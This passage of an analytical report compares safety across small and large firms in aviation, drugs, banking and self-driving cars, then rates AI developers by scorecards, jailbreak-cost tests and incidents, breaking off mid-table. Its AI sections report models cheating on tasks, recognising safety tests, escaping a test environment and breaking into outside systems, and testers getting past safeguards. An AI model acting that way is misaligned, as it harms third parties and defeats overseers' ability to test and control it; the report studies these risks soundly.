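The differences between the groups are statistically clear for incidents but not for accidents, and airlines have some choice about which incidents they report. Rose left out commuter airlines, so even the small airlines in the sample were fairly large. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the biggest airlines more closely, or that big airlines can raise money more easily in a bad year. Either would make big airlines' safety spending depend less on recent profits.

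According to BYU, a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. The riskiest airlines were those close to their profit goal, perhaps because a small saving on safety could help them reach it. This suggests that a company in deep financial trouble isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

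### New airlines after deregulation

The United States removed most federal controls on airline fares and routes after 1978, and new airlines entered the market. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviews research on whether they were more dangerous than established ones. Kanafani and Keeler compared the records of 25 entrants from 1982 to 1985 with those of established airlines and found no significant difference in total accident rates or federal inspection ratings. Evans studied 105 airlines and estimated that entrants had less than half the accident rate of established airlines in otherwise similar conditions. Evans thought regulators might have watched newly licensed airlines more closely.

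Studies of deaths suggest the opposite. Barnett and Higgins (1989) calculated in *Airline Safety* that recent entrants had twelve times the death risk per flight of the established trunk airlines between 1979 and 1986. But only three of the 19 entrants had any domestic passenger deaths, each from a single crash, so one fewer crash would have changed the result a great deal.

Small airlines make too few flights for their accident records to be a good measure of their safety. At the average rate of about three accidents per million departures, an airline with 50,000 flights a year would have an accident about once every seven years. An airline of that size with twice the average risk would still have a 30% chance of having no accidents during the four years of Kanafani and Keeler's study.

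Inexperience may explain part of the difference in deaths. Rose found that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents, though experience had little effect on accidents overall. Entrants also had more pilot-error accidents per million departures (0.60) than the trunk airlines (0.16). This evidence makes an airline's age a better explanation than its size, but it comes from few crashes.

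Commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft on short routes, had clearly worse safety records than the large trunk airlines. From 1979 to 1985 they had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 for trunk airlines. The rate for the 20 largest commuter airlines was 0.67. The effect of company size is hard to separate here from differences in aircraft, airports and law. Commuter airlines operated under weaker safety rules, and after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened those rules in 1978, their death rate fell by more than half. Commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny, a larger carrier, matched the safety record of the jet airlines.

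### ValuJet and Boeing

People who think new airlines are dangerous usually cite ValuJet, a low-cost airline that began flying in 1993. On May 11, 1996, one of its planes caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had packed oxygen generators without the required safety caps, and the generators started the fire in the cargo hold. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, blamed SabreTech, ValuJet for supervising SabreTech poorly, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for not requiring smoke detectors or fire suppression in that type of hold.

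ValuJet was young but profitable, earning about $68 million in 1995 on revenue of about $370 million, a much better margin than most airlines had. It had grown from two aircraft to about 50 in less than three years while relying on contractors for maintenance. Fast growth and weak supervision therefore explain the crash better than small size or poor finances. The FAA grounded the airline for more than three months, and in 1997 ValuJet merged with a smaller rival and took its name, AirTran.

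Rushing can be just as deadly at a large incumbent. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus that was winning over its customers, and two of the new planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced both crashes partly to flight-control software that relied on a single sensor. Boeing had a century-old business to protect, but it was also behind Airbus in that part of the market.

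Passengers seldom punish an airline or a type of aircraft for long. Rose describes a study of bookings after a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. One in three passengers who would normally have chosen a DC-10 avoided it in the first two weeks, but bookings recovered to within 10% of their earlier level in eight weeks. Another study found that an airline's share price fell about 1.5% on average in the two days after a fatal accident with passengers on board. Concern for reputation may therefore do little to restrain companies, even when an accident is widely known.

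### Drug companies with only one drug

Small drug companies are slower to abandon weak products, according to Guedj and Scharfstein's *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004). They followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002, all sponsored by publicly traded companies. They classed a company as early-stage if its annual revenue was below $30 million. Phase I trials mainly test safety on a few patients, phase II trials test whether the drug works, and phase III trials repeat the test on up to several thousand patients.

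Early-stage companies moved 61% of their drugs into phase II within two years, while mature companies moved 45%. But tumours shrank in only 6% of the phase II patients who took early-stage companies' drugs, compared with 12% of those who took mature companies' drugs. The difference came mostly from early-stage companies with plenty of cash.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage, less than $30 million in cash | Early-stage, more cash |
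| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs entering phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Share moved to phase II within two years | 45% | 51% | 76% |
| Share of those moved to phase III within three years | 35% | 25% | 3% |

Guedj and Scharfstein explain this by what a manager loses when a project ends. Let p be the chance that a phase II trial succeeds, X the value of success, I the cost of the trial and A what the company could get for the drug by stopping. The company should continue only if

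pX − I ≥ A

If stopping would mean losing a job or years of specialised knowledge, a manager gets a private benefit b from continuing, which is added to the left side. Suppose a $20 million trial has a 5% chance of leading to a $300 million drug, and the abandoned drug would be worth nothing. The trial loses $5 million on average, so shareholders would want to stop. A founder who values keeping the company alive at $6 million would continue. Outside investors would refuse to pay for such a trial, but a company with enough cash doesn't have to ask them.

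Managers at a large company can drop one drug and work on another, so they have less reason to cling to any one drug. The results barely changed after allowing for the possibility that early-stage companies take bigger gambles because their drugs are more original or have larger markets. Inexperience is harder to rule out, though it wouldn't easily explain why companies with more cash did so much worse. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, an analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects, points out that companies also weigh commercial prospects when they choose which drugs to test.

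The study measures wasted trials and doesn't show that early-stage companies injured more patients. The regulator also stops most weak drugs before they reach the public. For frontier AI, the finding is a warning about companies with one product and a lot of cash, a description that fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Google. The effect may be smaller in AI, because a developer that cancels a model can use the same staff and chips to train the next one within months.

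Supervision by a large partner may not help much. About 63% of the early-stage companies' drugs were backed by an alliance, usually with a large drug company, but they moved into phase II at almost the same rate as those without one. So Microsoft's and Amazon's investments in AI developers are not by themselves a reason to expect more caution.

### Small workplaces and small companies

A worker at a small site is much more likely to die in an accident than one at a large site, but a small site can belong to a large company. Mendeloff and colleagues at the research organisation RAND separated site size from company size in a 2006 study of 17,481 deaths that the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, investigated between 1992 and 2001. Those deaths exclude most road accidents and assaults. The table gives yearly deaths per 100,000 workers in manufacturing, excluding logging, which is unusually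 dangerous and consists mostly of small companies.

| Workers in the whole company | Site with 1–19 workers | Site with 20–49 workers | Site with 100–249 workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–19 | 3.3 | – | – |
| 20–49 | 21.7 | 2.3 | – |
| 100–249 | 22.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 or more | 8.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Site size explains death rates much better than company size does. In companies with at least 1,000 workers, the death rate at the smallest sites is more than five times the rate at sites with 100 to 249 workers. Among the smallest sites, those that belong to the smallest companies are the safest.

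The RAND researchers suggest that an owner who works on site may feel more responsible for the staff than a hired manager, but they had no direct evidence for this. Small sites may also do more dangerous kinds of work. A large AI company could have a similar problem if a small team runs a dangerous experiment far from the company's safety staff. The company's total headcount would then be a poor guide to how well anyone supervises the work.

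OSHA exempts sites with fewer than 11 workers from routine inspections, although the smallest sites have the highest death rates. RAND found little sign that the exemption raised death rates, which fell at least as fast at exempt sites as at other sites. Inspecting small sites costs more per worker, so a regulator with a limited budget may prevent more deaths by visiting larger sites, even though each worker there faces less danger.

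### Large plants that pollute more

Some of the clearest evidence against large companies comes from the chemical industry. *Organizational Size and Pollution* (Grant, Jones and Bergesen, 2002) used the US government's register of toxic emissions and found that large chemical plants released toxins at a significantly higher rate than small ones. The difference was greater when the plant was a branch or belonged to a major company. *Are Subsidiaries More Prone to Pollute?* (Grant and Jones, 2003) found higher rates at subsidiaries too, which fits the evidence that companies take less care when the law limits what they can lose.

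Plants in Mexico showed the opposite pattern. *Plant size, industrial air pollution, and local incomes* (2002) reports that plants with 20 or fewer workers released more airborne particles per employee than larger plants in the same sector. The two studies measured different pollutants in countries with different levels of enforcement, so neither gives a general rule about size. The same paper found that small plants in Brazil were dirtier but that large ones caused most of the harm to people. A regulator there would reduce more harm by starting with the large plants.

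### Banks that expect a rescue

A very large company may take more risk because it expects the government to save it. Suppose a bank can make an investment with a 90% chance of gaining $10 billion and a 10% chance of losing $100 billion. On average it would lose $1 billion:

90% × $10 billion − 10% × $100 billion = −$1 billion

If the bank expects the government to cover half of any loss, the same investment is worth $4 billion to it, so it goes ahead. Lenders who expect a rescue make the problem worse, because they have less reason to charge a risky bank higher interest. A small bank whose failure would harm few people can't count on this help.

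Laeven, Ratnovski and Tong (2014), in *Bank Size, Capital Requirements, and Systemic Risk*, compared large banks in many countries during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Larger banks and banks with less capital had higher risk of their own and higher systemic risk, which is the damage a bank could do to the rest of the financial system if it got into trouble. Larger banks may have taken more risk because they expected to be rescued, or because owners have poor control over managers in large organisations. The study doesn't separate these two explanations.

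The same economists qualify the result in *Bank size and systemic risk* (2014). Large banks that traded more in financial markets, or had more complicated structures, created more systemic risk (danger to others) without being more likely to fail themselves. Demsetz and colleagues, studying an earlier and calmer period, had found that size made almost no difference to an American bank's own risk.

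Some measures of systemic risk exaggerate the role of size. Varotto and Zhao (2018), in *Systemic risk and bank size*, studied American and European banks from 2004 to 2012 and found that size largely drives the usual indicators. Their size-adjusted measures often predicted trouble in the financial crisis better. They give the example of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender far smaller than the biggest banks. Its customers queued to withdraw their savings in 2007, and the government took it over the next year.

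In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee some of the company's borrowing for data centres. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the company didn't want such guarantees, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout. The government would find it hard to refuse one if hospitals, banks and the armed forces came to depend on a single developer. The FAA suspended ValuJet's flights after an accident, but the same dependence could make a regulator reluctant to suspend that developer's models after one.

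### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest comparison to frontier AI, because companies have raced to release a learning system that can hurt people who never agreed to use it. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber hadn't designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. It had cut the staff in each test car from two to one, and the remaining operator was watching a video on a phone.

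At the time, investors valued Uber at about $70 billion, but it was losing billions of dollars a year and was far behind in self-driving technology. The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reported about 5,600 miles in California. The roads and the definitions of an intervention differed, but not by enough to explain the gap. Being behind explains Uber's haste better than being small does.

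Cruise was a start-up that General Motors had bought in 2016. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators.

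GM's money and reputation didn't prevent any of this. Afterwards, Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion. Once a project has hurt people, a parent company with an established business may be quicker than a start-up to end it.

Waymo has the best published safety record. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and by the company's own analysis they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. A joint study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims. These figures are weaker evidence on deaths, because at the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only one or two over Waymo's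 distance. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

Tesla is also very large, but its safety evidence is weaker. It reported in late 2025 that drivers using its Full Self-Driving software travelled about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with a national average of about 700,000. These drivers supervise the software and can correct its mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how safely the software drives alone. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025 with an employee in each car. By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, according to the news site Electrek, which estimated the distance. Many were minor, and Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault.

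Size explains little here, since all four projects had rich owners or investors. Whether a company was ahead or behind fits the safety records better, because Waymo, the leader, has the best record, and the serious failures at Uber and Cruise happened while they were trying to catch up. But safety could also be the cause of the lead, since a company that makes safer cars can remove the human driver sooner. Waymo's project also began in 2009, and Google's profits allowed it to wait many years for revenue. Money seems to have let Waymo take its time, whereas early-stage drug companies spent theirs on weak trials.

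### What applies to frontier AI

Regulation may explain much of new airlines' good safety record. An airline needs a licence before its first commercial flight, and a drug company needs approval before it can sell a drug. No American law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. Evans's result therefore gives little reason to expect new AI developers to be as safe as established ones, unless someone watches them as closely as the FAA watched new airlines. Profits could also affect safety more in AI, where companies decide for themselves how much testing to do.

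AI developers also lack a track record that would show which of them are careless. Researchers struggled to compare accident rates even among airlines, which make millions of flights a year. If one AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance, the first still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and the second about 99%. Smaller failures are easier to count, but the companies with the fewest may not be the ones best prepared for a catastrophe.

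None of these industries has a shared hazard on the scale that people fear from AI. The ValuJet crash killed the people on one aircraft, and other airlines kept flying. Banking comes closest, because one bank's failure can bring down others, but a government can repair much of the damage with money, which it couldn't do after an engineered pandemic. Airlines also became safer by learning from crashes. In 1998, for example, the FAA required smoke detectors and fire suppression in the type of cargo hold where ValuJet's fire began. AI developers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake if the first serious accident is global.

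## How do large and small AI developers compare on safety ratings, tests and incidents?

There have been few serious AI accidents to compare, so the direct evidence on size and safety comes from expert ratings, published test results, outsiders' attempts to get past safeguards, and some incidents. In this section, a large developer has yearly revenue above $10 billion or belongs to a company with that much revenue. A small developer had revenue under $1 billion in late 2025 and has no such parent company.

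### An expert scorecard

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and how it treats whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert graded only some of the domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The table shows the overall score, which is the average of the six domain scores, and the grades for three domains.

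| Developer | Country | Size | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | Large, began as a start-up | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | US | Large, began as a start-up | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | Large before AI | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | Large before AI | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | China | Small | 0.88 | F | D− | C− |
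| Alibaba | China | Large before AI | 0.87 | F | D− | C− |
| xAI | US | Large since SpaceX bought it | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | Small | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | Small | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The six large developers average 1.63 and the three small ones 0.56, which seems to suggest that large companies are more careful. But the gap between two of the large developers, Anthropic and xAI, is nearly twice the gap between the averages.

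The result also depends on what "large" means. The three developers that had a big business before they entered AI average 1.40, and the six that didn't average 1.21. Those six hold both the top two places and the bottom three. A company's score is therefore only weakly related to its size when it entered AI, and is more closely related to its size now. One reason may be that a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can afford to hire testers and write long reports.

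A well-funded developer can still get a poor grade. xAI's grade on the index fell from a D in the winter 2025 edition to an F in the summer 2026 edition, even though SpaceX bought the company in between. The scandal over Grok's sexualized images, which began before the purchase, probably explains some of the drop.

### Grades for documents and grades for behaviour

Much of the gap in safety ratings between small and large developers comes from differences in what they publish. Z.ai gets an F for risk assessment, compared with Google's C+, because the experts found almost nothing from Z.ai to assess. The "current harms" domain is closer to measuring what models do, since it covers results on public safety benchmarks, how well safeguards resist tampering, and known incidents. In this domain, Z.ai's C− is just below Google's C and a full grade above Meta's D−.

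The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method can't easily separate poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it can't check companies' claims. Z.ai could run excellent tests in private and still get an F. Poor disclosure is a less convincing explanation for Mistral's score, because its models also did badly on the benchmarks.

The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't, so each group contains both large and small developers. Answering helps a company's grade, because one of the 37 indicators is whether it completed the survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with such a ban, as well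 as for its conduct.

### Comparisons within one country

None of the three small developers in the index is American, while five of the large ones are, so the difference between the two averages is hard to separate from a difference between countries. According to the institute, the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own leadership on safety.

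Size doesn't predict how developers rank within either China or the United States. China is the only country with both large and small developers in the index. Alibaba has more than a hundred times Z.ai's revenue, but their scores are almost identical, and DeepSeek's is lower. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI, which began as start-ups, score higher than Google and Meta, but xAI, the youngest of the five, scores lowest.

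In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, published safety tests of two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai, according to the newsletter ChinAI. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. These tests could have provided a better comparison, but CAICT anonymized most of the results, so outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba did better than the two start-ups.

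### Who kept their promises

Seven of the nine companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul, and each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published one, and Mistral and Z.ai hadn't. The split doesn't match company size exactly, because xAI was still an independent start-up with little revenue when it published its framework. The Future of Life Institute's experts considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding, because nothing in the framework connects a breach to a decision about release. All four higher-scoring American developers have since weakened pledges to pause.

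DeepSeek, which didn't sign in Seoul, published a policy on systemic risks around the start of December 2026, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). The policy sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the company's most advanced models, so the index's F for DeepSeek's safety framework is out of date.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the White House two years before. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. Fewer than half of the 16 were start-ups, so some of those eleven must be large companies. Wang and colleagues relied on public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it could score zero.

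### What Chinese developers publish

The best comparison of small and large developers in the same country comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found published safety results it could match to a specific model for 31 of them.

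| Developers | Models released | Models with safety results | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, StepFun) | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Four large companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu) | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| The large companies without Alibaba | 302 | 4 | 1.3% |

The start-ups published results about three times as often as the large companies, the opposite of the pattern in the scorecard's averages. Alibaba lists every variant of a model separately, which makes its share look smaller, but the gap is wider without Alibaba.

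SemiAnalysis warns against using these figures to rank companies. Suppose two developers each test one model and publish the results. One releases only that model and the other also releases nine smaller versions, so the first has a disclosure rate of 100% and the second 10%, even though they did the same testing. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because most of the start-ups are only a few years old, while some of the large companies were already releasing models in 2021, when few developers published safety results.

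Large and small developers both publish very little about safety. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models, though the companies may have tested them privately. Only nine models had safety results published at or before launch, when customers and regulators could have made the most use of them.

Disclosure is also a poor measure of how safe a model is. SemiAnalysis found that Z.ai had published safety results for GLM-5.3 at launch, which is rare for a Chinese frontier model. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and reported that its safeguards were weak and that people could easily use it to produce harmful content (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

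The same tests suggest that weak safeguards matter more now because GLM models have become better at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave several models 100 tasks that involved exploiting such flaws. It reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and its own Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6% (quoted in Willison, 2026). The previous GLM model, GLM-5.2, never succeeded. Anthropic offers Mythos only to selected organisations, while Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights for anyone to download.

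### How well safeguards hold

Outside testers can measure safeguards without relying on what a company chooses to publish. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get past each one's safeguards reliably. It counted a method as reliable if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

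| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a reliable bypass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

All four developers are large, so size can't explain the more than 240-fold difference between the strongest and weakest safeguards. Google has by far the oldest and most profitable business of the four, but its model did much worse than those of two former start-ups. This counts against the idea that an established business to protect is enough to make a company careful. Lack of money can't explain Google's result either, because FAR.AI found that other developers already defended against every weakness it exploited.

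FAR.AI says a skilled attacker could probably do better than its automated tools, so even the best results may overstate a model's safety. Anthropic might also have done worse in an earlier test. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June because someone had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the restrictions ended on June 30, a month before FAR.AI published its results.

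The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reached a bleaker conclusion about the same four companies. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking a power grid or building an explosive. The platforms were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and each produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026). The GAO ran its tests in the spring, before Fable 5 came out, and looked at different dangers than FAR.AI did. Its results identify the platforms only by letter, so nobody can use them to rank the companies.

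Small developers mostly do poorly in the tests that include them. FAR.AI found that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time (Pelrine, *Security Stress Test*). The model also still had a publicly known weakness from the previous model.

But some large developers do worse than small ones. The security company F5 publishes monthly security scores for AI models, where higher is safer. In July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 47 and xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 16 (F5 Labs, 2026). A month later, xAI's newer Grok 4.5 entered the ranking in last place (F5 Labs, *AI Insights August 2026*, 2026).

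Newer tests show similar variation among large developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds and how often the model cheats on ordinary tasks. The table shows its results for three models from November 2026.

| Model | Developer | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating on tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
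| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

An attacker who can keep trying has a better chance of success than the small percentages for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 44% chance of getting chemical weapons help at least once from Gemini 4 Neon and a 13% chance from GPT-6.2 Astra.

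Models from the same company can also differ a great deal, so a test of one model is weak evidence about its developer. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. Nemotron-3 Ultra, from the chipmaker Nvidia, did very well in the August 2026 update of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2025), scoring 95, close to Anthropic's models. But another Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was the easiest to break in a public contest Gray Swan held in November, in which more than 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. Attempts on it succeeded 11.4% of the time, against 0.3% for the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

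### What the tests leave out

Small developers' safety scores depend partly on how testers treat open-weight models. The Safety Index that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026 covers 56 models. It rewards them for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), its testers use closed models through the developer's own service, including any filters that block dangerous requests, but run open-weight models on their own computers without such filters.

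This is a realistic way to measure the danger to the public, because a criminal who downloads a model can leave out the filters too. But the score then partly reflects the decision to publish weights, as well as how carefully the developer trained the model. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in tests of how AI systems behave when they act on their own. Small developers mostly publish their weights, so comparisons by size and by openness tend to produce similar results. But Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 scored 93 in F5 Labs' August ranking, so open models don't always do badly.

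Some developers keep their models out of published safety results. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, leaves out models from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia because the providers barred testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. All three companies now have plenty of money for safety work. Small developers can also leave gaps in what they publish. When the US government's testing centre, CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2, the model's developer, Z.ai, had published no results of its own on how well it resists being hijacked while working as an agent.

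A model's behaviour can also change after a test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, regularly gives models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most models changed little in the month to November 5, but one Anthropic model went from answering 37% of harmless questions to answering 57%.

A more serious problem is that models can recognise a test and behave better than usual. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% on one measure of this ability, the highest of any model. Anthropic leads several of the rankings above, so its good results may overstate how safely its models behave in normal use.

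### Small developers that held something back

Several small Chinese developers took visible precautions in late 2026, after the Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence for its index. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web's October 2026 article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

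This precaution suits open-weight models because users can more easily retrain a model to stop refusing requests than teach it skills it never learned. But the previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the new model's improvement. It published the weights on November 4, less than two weeks after the release.

MiniMax, another start-up, left some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model and offered them only to a few Chinese research institutions, according to Ma. MiniMax said that M4 had shown during training and testing that it could escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems, and that the company then strengthened its defences. MiniMax reported this even though a small developer with a reputation for carelessness would have had good reason not to.

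These accounts come from the companies themselves, and Ma writes for a Chinese state newspaper that presents them as proof that the companies are responsible. Still, they show that small developers don't all behave alike. The index covers neither Moonshot nor MiniMax, and including them might raise its average for small developers.

### Break-ins during tests

The best-known incidents of 2026 all involved large developers. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded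 that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they tried to hide their actions.

OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face in July 2026. Meta and Google then confirmed similar cases. A Meta model hacked another company during testing, according to CNN's August 2026 article *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's September 2026 article *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

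No small developer has confirmed a break-in of this kind. That doesn't make small developers safer, because the number of incidents a company reports depends on several things besides how careful it is:

reported incidents = test runs × chance of a break-in per run × share noticed × share disclosed

The table applies this to two imaginary developers. Developer B is ten times as likely as Developer A to cause a break-in each time it runs a test.

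| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test runs in a year | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of a break-in per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected break-ins | 10 | 5 |
| Share the developer notices | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those it discloses | 100% | 50% |
| Expected reports | 8 | 0.5 |

Developer A would report 16 times as many incidents as Developer B, although its tests are much safer, because it tests more, monitors its models more closely and is more open about what it finds. A regulator that punished developers according to the number of incidents they reported would give them a reason to test, monitor and disclose less.

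More capable models also cause more incidents. In Anthropic's tests of software exploitation, GLM-5.2 never took control of a program, so its developer could have been very careless without causing a break-in that depended on this skill. Small developers' carelessness will matter more as their models catch up, and GLM-5.3 has already come close to Mythos Preview on those tests.

Counts of harm to users are also hard to compare between large and small developers. The Future of Life Institute's experts cite lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over suicides, a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety, and the images that Grok produced. These companies have far more users than small developers do, and bereaved families have more reason to sue a company that can pay damages.

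### Explanations other than size

Country, open weights and size are closely linked in this evidence. The typical small developer in the index is based outside the United States and publishes its weights, while the typical large one is American and mostly keeps its best models closed. The most useful comparison, which is missing here, would be a small American developer with a closed frontier model. xAI was the closest example until SpaceX bought it, and its record was poor, but one company is not enough to show whether size affects safety.

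Founders' beliefs may also matter. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose stated mission was to make AI benefit everyone. Without these two companies, the average score of the large developers in the index falls from 1.63 to 1.21. Mistral comes last, and the Future of Life Institute says its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. But stated beliefs are an unreliable guide, because Elon Musk warned about the dangers of AI for years before he founded xAI.

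The number of companies is also too small for firm conclusions. If the order of the nine developers in the index were random, the three small ones would do at least this badly about 5% of the time. That would normally be moderately strong evidence of a difference, but the calculation doesn't account for country. In China, the only country with both large and small developers in the index, the one large company ranks between the two small ones.

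## Did OpenAI and Anthropic become more cautious as they grew?

Comparisons between companies mix the effect of size with those of country, founders and openness. Following one company over time avoids much of this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown from start-ups into companies worth more than a trillion dollars. Both now publish more about their models' risks and let more outsiders examine the models than when they were small, but they have also weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

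The table sets each company's size beside its safety commitments, using the reported figure closest to each date.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Valuation | Staff | Safety commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| September 2023 | $0.1bn | $4bn | 160 | First framework, with a promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
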